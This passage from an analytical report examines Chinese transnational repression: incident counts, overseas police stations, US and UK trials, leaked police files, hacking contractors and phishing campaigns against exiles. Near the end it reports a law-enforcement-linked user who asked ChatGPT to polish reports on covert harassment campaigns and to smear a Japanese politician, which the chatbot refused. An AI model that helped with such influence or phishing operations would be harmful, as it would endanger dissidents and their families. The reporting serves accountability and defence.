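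### Why governments pursue exiles

Dukalskis and colleagues treat repression abroad as an extension of repression at home. A government that jails its opponents drives others into exile and then pursues them there. Democracies produce fewer exiles, tolerate more opposition and face courts and voters who may punish them for attacking citizens overseas, so the researchers expect them to do this less often. They still expect some cases, and two alleged Indian plots in 2023 to assassinate Sikhs in Canada and the United States are examples.

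Their note compares datasets and makes no causal claims, so these expectations are reasoned but untested. The counts fit them fairly well. Gorokhovskaia told the news agency that governments tend to act when elections put them under stress. She said most cases happen near the home country because immigration rules keep dissidents from getting far. Cambodians, for example, flee to Thailand and Russians to Turkey. She also called the practice a "low-cost way of maintaining a regime" and said the penalties soon fade, as they did after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018.

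Transnational repression is also an old practice. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the intelligence services of Argentina, Uruguay, Chile, Paraguay, Bolivia and Brazil pursued one another's opponents across South America in a joint campaign known as Operation Condor. They were protecting their own governments, which is the motive researchers give for most modern cases.

### China beside Turkey, Russia, Tajikistan, Iran and Rwanda

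The Congressional Research Service lists Freedom House's latest totals by country, and Tibetan Review's *China is top perpetrator of transnational repression in past one decade* (2025) lists the totals from the previous edition. The last column shows each country's latest total per million people, based on approximate populations of 1,400 million for China, 86 million for Turkey, 144 million for Russia, 10.5 million for Tajikistan and 91 million for Iran.

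| Government | 2014–2024 | 2014–2025 | Share of latest total | Incidents per million people at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 272 | 319 | 23% | 0.2 |
| Turkey | 157 | 160 | 12% | 1.9 |
| Russia | 86 | 100 | 7% | 0.7 |
| Tajikistan | 92 | 94 | 7% | 9 |
| Iran | 47 | 51 | 4% | 0.6 |

Tajikistan has about 40 times as many incidents per person as China. Rwanda is not among the ten states with the most incidents, so its count is at most 46, but agents of President Paul Kagame have hunted his critics around the world for nearly two decades.

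Home population is a crude basis for comparison, because people are exposed to transnational repression when they live abroad. China looks worse when incidents are compared with the number of migrants. It was the origin of 12 million of the world's 272 million migrants in 2019, or about 4%, but of 23% of the incidents. That is roughly 27 incidents for every million migrants, against about 4 for the rest of the world. But the rest of the world includes many democracies that rarely pursue anyone. Tajikistan's rate would be higher than China's unless more than 3.5 million of its people, a third of the population, lived abroad. If the whole Chinese diaspora is counted, which Jardine and colleagues put at between 10 and 50 million, China's rate could be as low as 6 per million. A better comparison would use the number of exiles who criticise each government, which none of these figures measures.

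State capacity explains even less of the ranking. China has by far the largest resources of the five, and its campaigns against officials and businesspeople accused of corruption had reportedly brought back more than 4,000 people from over 70 countries by the end of 2017. Tajikistan has little money but can use its security ties with Russia. A weak state can ask a friendly police force to make an arrest, or circulate a name through Interpol, which national police forces use to share alerts. Interpol has only 45 people to check more than 10,000 requests for arrest notices a year. Capacity probably affects how many countries a government can reach and how much quiet surveillance it can carry out, but the count mostly excludes such surveillance.

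The totals do not show how violent the incidents were. Iran's count is less than a sixth of China's, but it includes plots to kidnap or kill an Iranian-American dissident in New York. An American court sentenced two organised-crime leaders to 25 years each for those plots. The recorded Uyghur cases that go beyond intimidation are detentions and forced returns, mostly carried out by host governments.

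Not every dataset puts China first. A database by Dukalskis, described in the 2022 research note, records 1,177 incidents by authoritarian states from 1991 to 2019. Uzbekistan leads with 195, followed by China with 167, North Korea with 156, Turkey with 111 and Russia with 74. The longer period includes years before Xi Jinping's rule, and the sources and definitions also differ. China is near the top of both lists, but whether it ranks first depends partly on the years counted.

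### What the base rate does to the evidence

Six of the ten governments with the most incidents in Freedom House's database have no realistic prospect of ruling other countries: Tajikistan, Egypt, Turkmenistan, Cambodia, Uzbekistan and Belarus. Together they account for 369 incidents, more than China. That a government represses its exiles is therefore weak evidence that it wants to rule other states. More than a quarter of all countries do it, so the likelihood ratio would be below 4 even if every state bent on ruling others did it too. The ratio moves closer to 1 when the comparison is limited to autocracies, which is the right comparison because China is already known to be one.

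Other governments often help with transnational repression too. Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* reports that host-country authorities cooperated in 780 of 1,219 incidents up to 2024. Kenya's foreign minister admitted in 2025 that his country's police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and officials defended the operation by citing the national interest and trade with Uganda. If Uganda, which is not a great power, can get this kind of help from a larger economy, then China's ability to get it is weak evidence that Beijing has an unusual desire to control other governments. The pressure Beijing can apply when a government hesitates may be stronger evidence.

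Most governments on the list go after opponents, but Lemon and colleagues conclude that Beijing, unlike other regimes, has often targeted Uyghurs with no political involvement because of their ethnicity. A Uyghur student in Cairo could lose his freedom without having criticised the Party. This rarer behaviour deserves more weight than the totals, and it supports the forecast for level 1 that, with fewer obstacles, Beijing would probably reach many more people who had never opposed it. It is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat foreigners, because Beijing regards Uyghurs abroad as members of the Chinese nation.

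Freedom House's figures could not have shown much about foreigners, because the organization recommends a definition that covers only people with a national connection to the state pursuing them. The Congressional Research Service reports some debate about whether to widen that definition. Under the narrow definition, a threat from Beijing to a Canadian professor with no ties to China would not count as transnational repression.

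## Overseas police stations and agents in court cases and official inquiries

A prosecutor must prove to a jury that a government was behind an incident, while a defence lawyer contests the evidence. This is a stricter test than the good grounds a researcher needs to record the incident in a database. It is useful for the overseas police stations, because a campaign group brought them to light and Beijing denies that they were police stations. Since 2022 several governments have investigated the stations, and juries in New York and London have heard evidence about who gave orders to China's helpers abroad.

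### How the stations came to light

Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group in Madrid, searches official Chinese publications for evidence of abuses. In September 2022 it published a list of 54 "service stations" that Chinese police forces had opened abroad. *Patrol and Persuade*, its follow-up that December, raised the total to at least 102 in 53 countries. The local police forces of Nantong, Wenzhou, Qingtian and Fuzhou had set them up. According to Kommersant's *«Надзор и принуждение»*, Italy had the most, with 11, and in some countries, including Russia and Greece, the group could not work out which city a station was in.

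Beijing could hardly deny that these offices existed, since the police forces had described them on their own websites, but it gave a different account of their purpose. CNN's *China operating over 100 police stations across the world* (2022) reported the foreign ministry's position that the sites were staffed by volunteers and helped expatriates with tasks such as renewing a driving licence, because Covid-19 had kept people from going home to do it.

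Parts of this account do not fit the documents well. Safeguard Defenders traced the first sites to February 2016, about four years before the pandemic. It also found that one police network had hired 135 people for its first 21 stations, and it located a three-year contract for a worker in Stockholm. The claim about paperwork is at least partly true, since American prosecutors accept that the New York office helped people renew licences. But renewing a country's official documents is consular work, and CNN notes that doing it outside an embassy or consulate is illegal unless the host state has explicitly agreed.

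The main dispute is over whether the offices also did police work, especially "persuasion to return", the Chinese term for getting a suspect to come home without an extradition request. It relies on coercion by proxy, and someone abroad may also find the suspect and press the demand in person. Kommersant cites an official Chinese figure of 210,000 people returned in the year to April 2022, more than 600 times the number of incidents that Freedom House attributes to China over 12 years. The figure does not show how many of them were threatened or how many dealt with an overseas station.

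Safeguard Defenders links the return of individuals to China to stations in Serbia, Spain and a Paris suburb. It says undercover operatives at the Paris-area station coerced a Chinese citizen into going back. Three cases are not many for a network of more than 100 sites, but a person who has returned to China to face charges is in no position to tell a foreign researcher how it happened.

### The count of 1,247

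Beijing later told governments that the stations had closed. In *A Formula for Repression*, published by Safeguard Defenders on 6 November 2026, Laura Harth argues that the police took down their signs but kept working through ordinary Chinese associations. Radio Free Asia's *移植”网格”到海外 智库揭中国借全球华社组监控网络* (2026) reported the same conclusion, that control over emigrants had expanded since the signs came down, although the two studies counted different things.

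| | 2022 studies | November 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Sites that Chinese police forces called overseas service stations or centres | Associations that a Chinese authority had designated as liaison points |
| Number | At least 102 | 1,247 |
| Countries | 53 | At least 91 |
| Chinese authorities involved | 4 local police forces | 74 authorities, including more than 10 police forces in five provinces |
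| Sites in Canada | 5 | 18 |

Head Topics' *Safeguard Defenders reports 1,247 Chinese overseas police liaison points in 91 countries* calls the rise a twelvefold increase, and Antena 3's *Poliția chineză operează în Europa*, relaying an article in Politico, describes almost 1,250 police outposts. Neither description is reliable, because the network also works for prosecutors, courts and justice bureaus, and most of the 74 authorities are apparently not police forces. An association that helps a court in Fujian send papers to a husband in Milan might count as a liaison point even if it has never monitored a dissident. Harth prefers the term "networked system" to separate police stations, according to UA.News' *Rights group reports 1,247 Chinese contact points in 91 countries*.

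More broadly, the study argues that the Party has begun to apply its domestic "grid" to emigrants. The grid divides Chinese towns and villages into blocks of a few hundred households, each with a worker who keeps a file on every resident (Graceffo, 2026, *How China Took Its Surveillance Grid From Tibet And Xinjiang*). Safeguard Defenders counts five new national policies since late 2024 that provide for more such work abroad. *How the CCP Is Exporting Its Anti-Cult Surveillance Grid to 91 Countries* (Introvigne, 2026) stresses the grid's attention to religious groups that Beijing bans as *xie jiao*, roughly "evil cults".

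A policy and a list of designated associations are good evidence of intent, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Milan or Toronto keeps files on neighbours. The designated associations are also a small share of Chinese organisations abroad. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, identified 575 organisations in Canada and at least 967 in the United States with links to the united front. Safeguard Defenders alleges 18 liaison points in Canada and a little over 40 in the United States, equivalent to about 3% and 4% of those totals.

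Harth says police forces have learned since 2022 to avoid naming the associations they work with. If so, official publications now reveal less about police activity than they used to, and the number could understate that activity even if it overstates harmful activity in general.

### What host governments found

By December 2022, at least 13 countries had opened investigations, by CNN's count. In October 2022, Ireland's foreign ministry told the Chinese embassy to close a Fuzhou police office in central Dublin, which had opened without permission. Days later, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, ordered offices in Amsterdam and Rotterdam to close for the same reason. The closures confirm that the offices existed and that Beijing had bypassed the host governments. They do not confirm more serious allegations, such as threats against exiles, because officials did not need to prove those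 to establish that the offices lacked permission.

British police visited three sites that Safeguard Defenders had listed, in Croydon, Hendon and Glasgow. In June 2023 the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, told Parliament that they had found no evidence of illegal activity on behalf of the Chinese state at these sites. He thought that publicity and police attention had probably suppressed whatever administrative work the sites once did, and he reported the embassy's assurance that all such stations had closed permanently. The finding is only limited evidence against the campaigners' claims, because the police visited after months of headlines and the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service did not take effect in its present form until 20 December 2023. In June 2023 an office could have gathered information for Beijing without breaking any law that the police could easily apply.

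In Canada, the federal police closed an investigation into two community centres in Montreal without bringing charges, and the centres are now suing the federal government. Canadians do not yet know whether the centres did nothing wrong or the police could not prove what they suspected. Such an accusation can damage an organisation that helps newcomers, and no court has found that these two deserved it. Gary Anandasangaree, Canada's public safety minister, was cautious about the 2026 study because nobody had yet investigated its specific allegations, according to Head Topics' *China Expands Illegal Overseas Police Stations to 1250 Centers Globally*.

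France may have gone furthest against a station. The Tribune's *China expands global surveillance network with 1,247 overseas liaison points* reports that the authorities expelled the de facto president of a Chinese business association in 2025 over links to a Fuzhou police station. It also reports that France's highest administrative court ruled in June 2026 that the station had served as a channel for China's Ministry of Public Security and for Party bodies that manage emigrants. If that is accurate, a court has ruled on what a European station was for, which the Irish and Dutch orders did not do. But the Tribune relies on the Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of Falun Gong, which China bans, so the ruling itself would be a much better source.

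### The Manhattan station on trial

The fullest public examination of a single station was a trial in Brooklyn. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government*), an official of the Ministry of Public Security ordered Lu Jianwang, Chen Jinping and others to set up an office in Manhattan's Chinatown in January 2022, and nobody told the American government. FBI agents searched the office that October and found a blue banner reading "Fuzhou Police Overseas Service Station, New York, USA". They also seized both men's phones and discovered that someone had deleted their messages with their contact at the ministry.

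Fortune (2024) described an office that filled a whole floor and offered basic services such as licence renewals. Chen pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to act as an agent of China. Lu, a 64-year-old American citizen, went to trial. He had been president of the America Changle Association, a club for people from Changle in Fujian province.

Sisak (2026), in *Was it a secret Chinese spy headquarters or a ping-pong parlor?*, reported that as the trial opened on 6 May 2026, prosecutors called the office a secret outpost with orders from Beijing to silence and intimidate pro-democracy dissidents. A dissident from California testified that he had been a target, and prosecutors said Lu's contact at the ministry had asked Lu to locate a pro-democracy advocate who had fled China. Lu's lawyer, John Carman, described the office as a social club with ping-pong and mahjong, whose leader arranged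 video calls with police stations in China so that members could renew licences while the pandemic kept them from travelling.

On 13 May the jury convicted Lu of acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government and of obstructing justice by destroying evidence. It acquitted him of conspiracy (Xu 2026, *Community Leader Convicted in Case Tied to Alleged Chinese “Overseas Police Station”*), a result that the prosecutors left out of their press release. He faces up to 30 years in prison, and his lawyer plans to appeal.

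The verdict proves less than the prosecutors' language suggests, because the jury could convict Lu without deciding that he had harassed anybody. According to TVB News' *New York man convicted of operating Chinese spy outpost* (2026), prosecutors consider even renewing licences for a foreign government a crime if the person doing it doesn't declare it. Newsday (2026) reported the prosecutors' claim that the messages Lu deleted had included orders to silence and intimidate dissidents, but those messages, which could have best shown what the ministry wanted, were destroyed.

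Still, the case undermines Beijing's account of Lu as a helpful volunteer, because a jury that had heard the defence concluded that he was acting for the Chinese state. Carman's argument that Lu would have gone free if he had told American officials about the paperwork comes close to conceding this. Chen's guilty plea is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim that the charges were fabricated, though it isn't conclusive, since a defendant may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence.

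### Operation Fox Hunt

Chinese police began Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring back people suspected of economic crimes who had gone abroad. It is now part of a larger campaign called Sky Net. Unlike Lu's office, Fox Hunt offers no service to the public.

China has a reasonable grievance, since some of these people probably did steal public money and neither the United States nor Britain has an extradition treaty with it. But a government that cannot get a suspect extradited is supposed to do without them. In July 2018 the Party's anti-corruption body openly listed "irregular measures" among its ways to bring fugitives back, and named kidnapping as a common one. Safeguard Defenders collected 283 accounts of returns outside any legal process, from at least 56 countries as well as Hong Kong and Macau, using only Chinese state and Party sources. Officials may embellish their successes, but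 they have no motive to invent kidnappings that embarrass China abroad.

A prosecution in Brooklyn shows how the campaign worked against one family. China accused Xu Jin, a former Wuhan official who had settled in New Jersey, of corruption. Chinese officials needed his address, so their intermediaries hired Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator. In April 2017 they flew Xu's elderly father to the United States to tell his son to return to China, and McMahon watched the visit in order to follow the father to Xu. In September 2018 two men left a note at Xu's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison.

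Federal prosecutors charged eight people in October 2020, but several were in China, beyond the court's reach. McMahon said he had believed he was working for a private company that wanted to recover stolen money. In June 2023 a jury convicted him and two other men of stalking, and found that McMahon and one of the others had also acted as illegal agents of China. In April 2025 a judge sentenced McMahon to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him that November.

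More than eight years passed between the father's flight and the pardon. The jury tried only the helpers, not the officials who planned the operation. One helper, a contractor, could plausibly claim that he had taken on an ordinary debt case. This was a good disguise because private firms trace debtors every day. A very similar story came up in London.

### The London case

On 7 May 2026, the day after Lu's trial opened, a jury at the Old Bailey convicted Chung Biu (Bill) Yuen and Chi Leung (Peter) Wai of assisting a foreign intelligence service. Yuen had served in the Hong Kong police for 37 years, retired as a superintendent, and then become office manager of the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office, which represents the city's government in London. Wai was a UK Border Force officer who also ran a security company and volunteered as a police constable.

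Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb explained in *R v Yuen and Wai Sentencing Remarks* (2026) that the prosecution had to show the men knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that their conduct was likely to give a foreign intelligence service material help in Britain. It did not have to prove that they intended to harm anybody. She found that they had in fact acted deliberately. Yuen received requests from a network of retired Hong Kong police officers and passed them to Wai, who searched the Home Office's confidential immigration database or hired people to carry out surveillance. Wai received £5,500 from Yuen and more than £50,000 in cash in a Hong Kong bank account.

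The judge relied on four episodes. In one, the two men exchanged immigration details about various people. Two others concerned a student activist and a pair of designers. The fourth, which took most of the effort, was the search for Monica Kwong, who had moved from Hong Kong to Pontefract, Yorkshire, with her young son. Her former employer accused her of a multi-million-pound fraud and had reported it to the Hong Kong police and to the Fox Hunt team on the mainland. She said she feared becoming the scapegoat for his own wrongdoing. The judge said she could not decide who was right.

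Wai found Kwong's address through the database. People he hired picked up a letter her father had sent to the boy, knocked on her door to hand it over and secretly filmed mother and son. In April 2024 the former employer flew in from Hong Kong with assistants and two retired police officers. Wai supplied a car and driver, private investigators, some with military experience, and a solicitor who spoke Mandarin and Cantonese. According to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Two men convicted of National Security Act offences*, members of the group pretended to be maintenance workers and poured water under the door to fake a leak. They then broke in, and the police arrested nine people. Kwong had already left, and the security services had hidden recording equipment in the flat.

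The student activist, whom the court called Witness N, had come from mainland China to take a master's degree and founded a network where members of the diaspora could talk freely. In March 2024 George Lee, one of the retired officers, asked for an investigation of her, falsely claiming that she owed him money. His file on her contained photographs, official details about her and her mother, and internet addresses that matched where she had gone online on three occasions. A retired policeman chasing a debt would not normally have such data. The judge also recorded that Witness N is worried about her family because the authorities in China have kept pressing her relatives to make her stop her activism and drop her asylum claim.

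The following month Lee forwarded a request, which he said came from Shanghai, about two Chinese designers, one of them a German citizen. The people who made it wanted to use a commercial dispute as an excuse to examine the pair's business and to see how information would flow in such an investigation.

Wai's conviction for misconduct in public office covered a longer period, from September 2022. He had looked up Nathan Law, an exiled activist on Hong Kong's wanted list, as part of a commission to watch him speak at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Wai told the jury that activists like Law deserved to be called "cockroaches". He also looked up a young protester who had shouted at a visiting Hong Kong politician, apparently as much out of wounded pride as for Beijing. He then asked the Home Office to review the man's asylum claim, which succeeded anyway.

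Yuen received eight years in prison and Wai ten. According to The Standard's *London ETO manager convicted under UK National Security Act*, the jury split 10 to 2 on the main charge and convicted Wai unanimously of misconduct. The jurors could not agree on a further charge of foreign interference over the entry into Kwong's flat. Los Angeles Times' *U.K. border official and former Hong Kong cop jailed for spying* (2026) lists British politicians critical of China among the targets that prosecutors described, but none of the four episodes concerned a politician. Hong Kong's government called the allegations "absolutely unrelated" to it and to its London office, and the Chinese embassy called the case a political farce.

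The evidence in this case is stronger for the claim that Chinese authorities benefit from and tolerate this work than for the claim that the top leadership directs each operation. Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS secures convictions in Hong Kong unlawful surveillance case* describes messages showing that people linked to the Hong Kong police and government gave the two men tasks and paid them, and that they used the trade office as a base. But in her remarks, the judge named retired officers as the source of requests and identified no serving official in Hong Kong or Beijing who gave an order. That is consistent with a state that wants to be able to deny its part, and also with former colleagues selling their contacts to a rich businessman as well as to the security services. The Kwong episode looks like a mixture of both.

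The Pontefract trip also shows how much labour such work takes. Several people crossed the world, and others drove up from London, to knock on the door of someone who was no longer there. Software could have done most of the earlier stages, such as searching databases, matching internet addresses and translating messages, at little cost, but someone would still have had to get through the door.

### What a trial settles and what it misses

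Safeguard Defenders can show that a Chinese police force claimed to have an office abroad, but it cannot seize phones or compel witnesses to testify. In the New York and London trials, investigators produced evidence of messages and payments, lawyers cross-examined witnesses, and prosecutors had to convince jurors to a high standard of what particular people had done. A researcher who relies on published documents can get far without answering the strongest argument against his interpretation, which Lu's lawyer spent a week putting to the jury.

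Juries give no reasons, though, and their verdicts settle only whether the facts fit the offence charged. Yuanjun Tang, who had spent 12 years in a Chinese prison over the 1989 protests and later became a well-known dissident in New York, admitted spying on fellow activists for the Ministry of State Security. He had let a Chinese intelligence officer into an online group with 140 members. According to Boston 25 News' *Chinese dissident who admitted spying for Beijing in the US*, his crime was failing to register as an agent of China, and the prosecutors wanted five years in prison.

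At Tang's sentencing in November 2026, four people who believed he had harmed them spoke in court. Several said that relatives in China had died in suspicious circumstances after the speakers' own activities became known, and one man linked a knife attack on him to Tang's spying. The judge said these claims could not be proven and gave Tang three years' probation. The judge was right to hold Tang responsible only for what the evidence showed. But finding out whether the families were right would require access to Chinese police records, hospitals and witnesses, which Beijing will not provide. Coercion by proxy takes place almost entirely beyond the reach of foreign courts, so even a perfect prosecution service would miss most of it.

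Other gaps come from the law and from the choices of those who enforce it. The London judge could base the men's sentences for assisting an intelligence service only on what they did after 20 December 2023, although the jury had heard about earlier activity. Police and prosecutors tend to take cases where they have an informant, a seized phone or an arrest at the scene. A state that has nobody to investigate such cases, or that wants Chinese investment, may bring none, and its record would then match that of a country where nothing happened. CNN notes that China had policing agreements with Italy, Croatia, Serbia and Romania, and Safeguard Defenders argues that joint patrols under such agreements helped prepare the way for the stations. A government that has agreed to share police work with China has less reason to prosecute Chinese policing on its territory.

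The targets in these cases were nearly all Chinese or Hong Kongers by origin, so the cases are solid evidence of control at level 1. They also show that Chinese agencies will break a host state's law on its own soil when they think they can get away with it. This conflicts with Beijing's professed respect for sovereignty, but China is far from the only state to do it. Russia has been accused of poisoning former spies in Britain, and the CIA abducted a terrorism suspect from an Italian street. Beijing's response to exposure may be more informative. It denied everything, took down the signs and told Britain that the stations had closed, which suggests that displeasing host governments still has consequences for it. An AI-dominant China would have much less need to care about their displeasure.

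### Claims that rest on campaigners or exile media alone

Romanian, Indian, Canadian, Ukrainian and Taiwanese media have reported the figure of 1,247, and all of those reports go back to the same study. So do reports that a liaison office in Brussels was assigned to compile information on prominent overseas Chinese. Both claims may be correct, since the group behind the study works from Chinese official sources that others can check, but repetition by journalists hasn't made them more certain.

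Other claims have even less evidence behind them. Graceffo, writing for the Epoch Times, reports a 2019 account by the police chief of Qingtian, the county that ran some of the stations. The chief said his force had recruited more than 1,000 informants overseas, that officers visited the families of targets for "educational persuasion", and that the system had foiled a plan to disrupt Xi Jinping's visit to the G20 summit in Germany in 2017. The account is a remarkable admission if genuine, but a county police chief might also say such things to impress his superiors. Nobody outside the force can check whether the 1,000 informants were active spies or names on a list.

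Human Rights in China says that about 100 pro-Beijing associations bused in supporters for Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and that assailants beat and pepper-sprayed protesters over three days. It also says police told Tibetan activists that they had not detained at least one assailant because he had diplomatic immunity. American police records could confirm or refute the immunity claim. If confirmed, it would point to an accredited official rather than a retired policeman or a contractor, a closer link to the Chinese state than anything the London jury heard.

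## Leaked files and digital traces of surveillance and harassment

The London and New York trials did not fully establish who in China had given the orders. Files from inside Chinese police offices and their contractors partly fill this gap. Officials wrote them for colleagues and superiors, so the files can show whom a police force targeted, what it hoped to achieve and how it rated its own results. Victims of threats or hacking usually have to guess at all of this.

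These files can also mislead, because leakers choose what to release, and officials reporting to their bosses and contractors writing to customers have good reason to exaggerate.

### The police files in "China Targets"

In April 2025 ICIJ published China Targets, an investigation with 42 media partners. Reporters interviewed 105 people in 23 countries, including Uyghurs, Tibetans, and dissidents from mainland China and Hong Kong. According to ICIJ, 60 believed Chinese officials or their proxies had followed or spied on them. Twenty-seven described online smear campaigns, 22 had received physical threats or been assaulted by civilian supporters of the Party, and 19 had received suspicious messages or experienced hacking attempts. Half said the harassment extended to relatives in China.

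ICIJ sought out people whom Beijing had targeted, so these numbers are not rates. But most of the 105 had not reported the threats to the authorities where they lived, which suggests that incident counts and prosecutions miss many cases.

The documents came from a different place. ICIJ's *What is the China Targets investigation?* explains that Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in the United States, supplied police records from Tekes and Shufu, two counties in Xinjiang, covering 2013 to 2018. The most useful is an 84-slide presentation from Tekes, dated 2013, which describes 18 methods for the "education, rehabilitation and control" of "key individuals", the police term for people they regard as threats. Several of the methods have names:

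- "Emotional influence of kinship" means using a person's family to stop their activism.
- "Cutting off oxygen" means reducing someone's income and controlling their bank accounts.
- "Pulling the ladder out of the house" means banning activists from coming back to China.

Officers should also sow distrust between associates and dig up immoral behaviour, since "No one is a saint and no one is immune to mistakes."

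These methods closely match the 105 people's accounts and the secretly recorded interrogations, calls and text messages that ICIJ compared them with, including exchanges between 11 security officers in China and nine targets abroad. In one recording, an officer told a parent that a child in the United States who kept writing about politics would either never get back into China or never get out again. Hong Kong's ban on paying absconders also resembles "cutting off oxygen", and the city's Security Bureau told ICIJ that it would pursue fugitives by "cutting off their funding sources".

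The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The Tekes police wrote their slides for controlling people in a rural county in Xinjiang, not abroad. Any police force that wanted to put pressure on somebody it couldn't arrest would also think first of family, money and reputation. The slides prove that Chinese police taught these methods as policy, but not that anyone in Beijing ordered them for use abroad. Still, they make it hard to dismiss the calls to exiles' parents as a few officers acting on their own.

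Two other sources deal directly with work overseas. One is an entry-level police textbook that the Guangdong provincial force edited in 2004. It describes "overseas research" separately from foreign intelligence work. The aim of this research is to identify people and organisations outside China that plot, direct or fund activities endangering the country's stability, and to report them to the top of the Party. The other source is a set of photographs and messages that a former secret police agent known as Eric gave to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. They record his exchanges with his superiors about operations against dissidents in countries such as Thailand and Cambodia, so they are closer to actual orders than the slides are.

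The textbook's definition is defensive, which matters for the lock-in premise. Police were to look abroad for threats to Party rule at home, and they were doing so eight years before Xi Jinping took power. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat whom China detained from 2018 to 2021, told ICIJ that the Party's essence had not changed, only its capabilities: "They can do more, so they do more." Kovrig is only one source and has reason to be bitter, but his view fits the 2004 textbook and the 2013 slides better than the view that the Party's ambitions are new.

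China Targets also found that more than half of the 106 Chinese non-governmental organisations with the right to attend and speak at United Nations meetings have close connections to the government or the Party. Activists who go to Geneva to criticise Beijing said that members of such groups harass them there. ICIJ also examined nearly 50 cases in which China had sought people through Interpol's arrest notices, known as red notices, and found dissidents, businesspeople and Uyghur advocates among the targets. In these cases Beijing used a legitimate channel for a purpose that Interpol's rules appear to forbid.

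### What i-Soon sold

In 2024 a leak exposed internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sells hacking services. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists, summarises the files in *Tall Tales* (April 2026). i-Soon's customers included the Ministry of State Security, the People's Liberation Army and local police bureaus. The company and its competitors offered spyware, kits for stealing passwords, devices to plant in hardware and social media monitoring. The United States and the European Union later imposed sanctions on i-Soon.

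The firm's prices were low. It charged $15,000 for access to a Vietnamese traffic police website and about $55,000 to collect data from Vietnam's economy ministry. Even the larger sum was less than the cash that reached Peter Wai's Hong Kong bank account in the London case. Citizen Lab concludes that such firms make their money on volume and that their prices make it much cheaper to target exiles.

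Hacking a neighbour's economy ministry is ordinary espionage, so the two prices for Vietnamese data are weak evidence of repression. The local police bureaus among the customers are more relevant, because their main job is keeping order in their own districts. A city police force has no obvious use for Vietnamese trade data, but it might well pay for the emails of a woman from that city who now runs a protest group in Toronto.

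A price list records what a company hoped to charge, however, and a sales pitch may describe access the company never had. The market for hacked data also makes it harder to tell what the state wanted. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including police officers, hackers for hire and employees of a private hacking company. According to Fortune (2025), the targets included dissidents, news organisations, American government agencies and universities. Citizen Lab notes that the indictment alleges some of the hackers broke in on their own initiative and then sold the data to the Chinese government. A name in a contractor's files may therefore reflect a salesman's guess about what the police would buy, not an order from them. The guess is still informative if customers kept paying, but it is weaker evidence about the top leadership than a signed instruction would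 be.

### What forensic work adds

Leaks are rare, so most of what is known about the hacking comes from the attacks themselves. In April 2025 Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, received a message that appeared to come from a well-known Uyghur film director. It led to an invitation to preview a documentary, with a link to a page that asked for his Google password. He grew suspicious and closed the page. Later he received a fake security alert in Traditional Chinese characters, which he doesn't read, and he contacted the Citizen Lab.

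From those messages, its researchers found more than 100 web domains that one group, which they call GLITTER CARP, had used over nine months, mainly to steal passwords. The group's targets included three Uyghur organisations, Tibetan activists (one of them a member of the Tibetan parliament in exile), a Taiwanese media organisation and Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist in Britain who received at least 13 such emails in a month. One of the Uyghur organisations and a Tibetan one also received messages from a fictitious researcher, with a link to a program that would have given the sender hidden access to the recipient's computer. ICIJ had earlier reported a separate malware attack on members of the World Uyghur Congress, one of the Uyghur organisations targeted.

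The second group, SEQUIN CARP, targeted journalists, particularly those behind China Targets. It posed as a real Beijing court employee accused of stealing enforcement funds, apparently creating a social media account in his name, and offered "documents" to Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated China Targets. She didn't open the link. Citizen Lab reports that GLITTER CARP targeted dozens of people, while ICIJ reports at least a dozen, so the exact number is uncertain.

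Both sets of attacks seem clumsy, but the known cases are disproportionately failures. A victim who notices nothing has no reason to call a laboratory, so a successful break-in may never come to light.

Citizen Lab concludes with high confidence that both groups are affiliated with the Chinese government, and with medium confidence that they are private contractors. The researchers relied on the choice of targets, the use of Simplified Chinese characters, a Chinese notification service in the attackers' software, and similar findings by the security companies Proofpoint, Volexity and Trend Micro. The researchers could not determine which agency gave the orders. ICIJ was both Citizen Lab's partner and a victim, so their accounts are not independent of each other, but the security companies reached their findings independently.

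Taiwanese investigators reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, when they accused two executives of a local company of renting out accounts on the messaging app LINE, at about $161 each, to a firm in the mainland city of Xiamen. Hackers used the accounts to impersonate journalists, and the investigators said the executives had "acted under the direction of the Chinese Communist Party's cyber army unit", as ICIJ reported. Prosecutors suspended the case by issuing deferred prosecution orders, according to The Record, so no court tested this claim. TaiwanPlus' *Two Taiwanese Charged for Aiding Chinese Espionage Ring* reports that the operation had run since 2023 and that officials said it caused no major data leaks.

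### One operator's reports

The most detailed internal account of online harassment came from a ChatGPT user whose account OpenAI banned and linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the user asked the chatbot to polish regular status reports on what Chinese police call "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. These requests exposed the reports to OpenAI.

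In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents of Japan and posts about the cost of living. The chatbot refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without the chatbot's help.

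OpenAI searched for public traces of what the reports claimed, with mixed results.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| 300 operators in one province, and similar teams in others | No independent evidence of the number |
| A hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The rare hashtag on several platforms, from accounts created mostly in late October 2025 |
| A fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the exiled dissident Jie Lijian | News reports of exactly this in 2023, and a matching account on X |
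| Thousands of false complaints that led X to restrict the dissident Hui Bo's account | The restriction, but not its cause |
| Operators posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her statements broke the law | No public trace |

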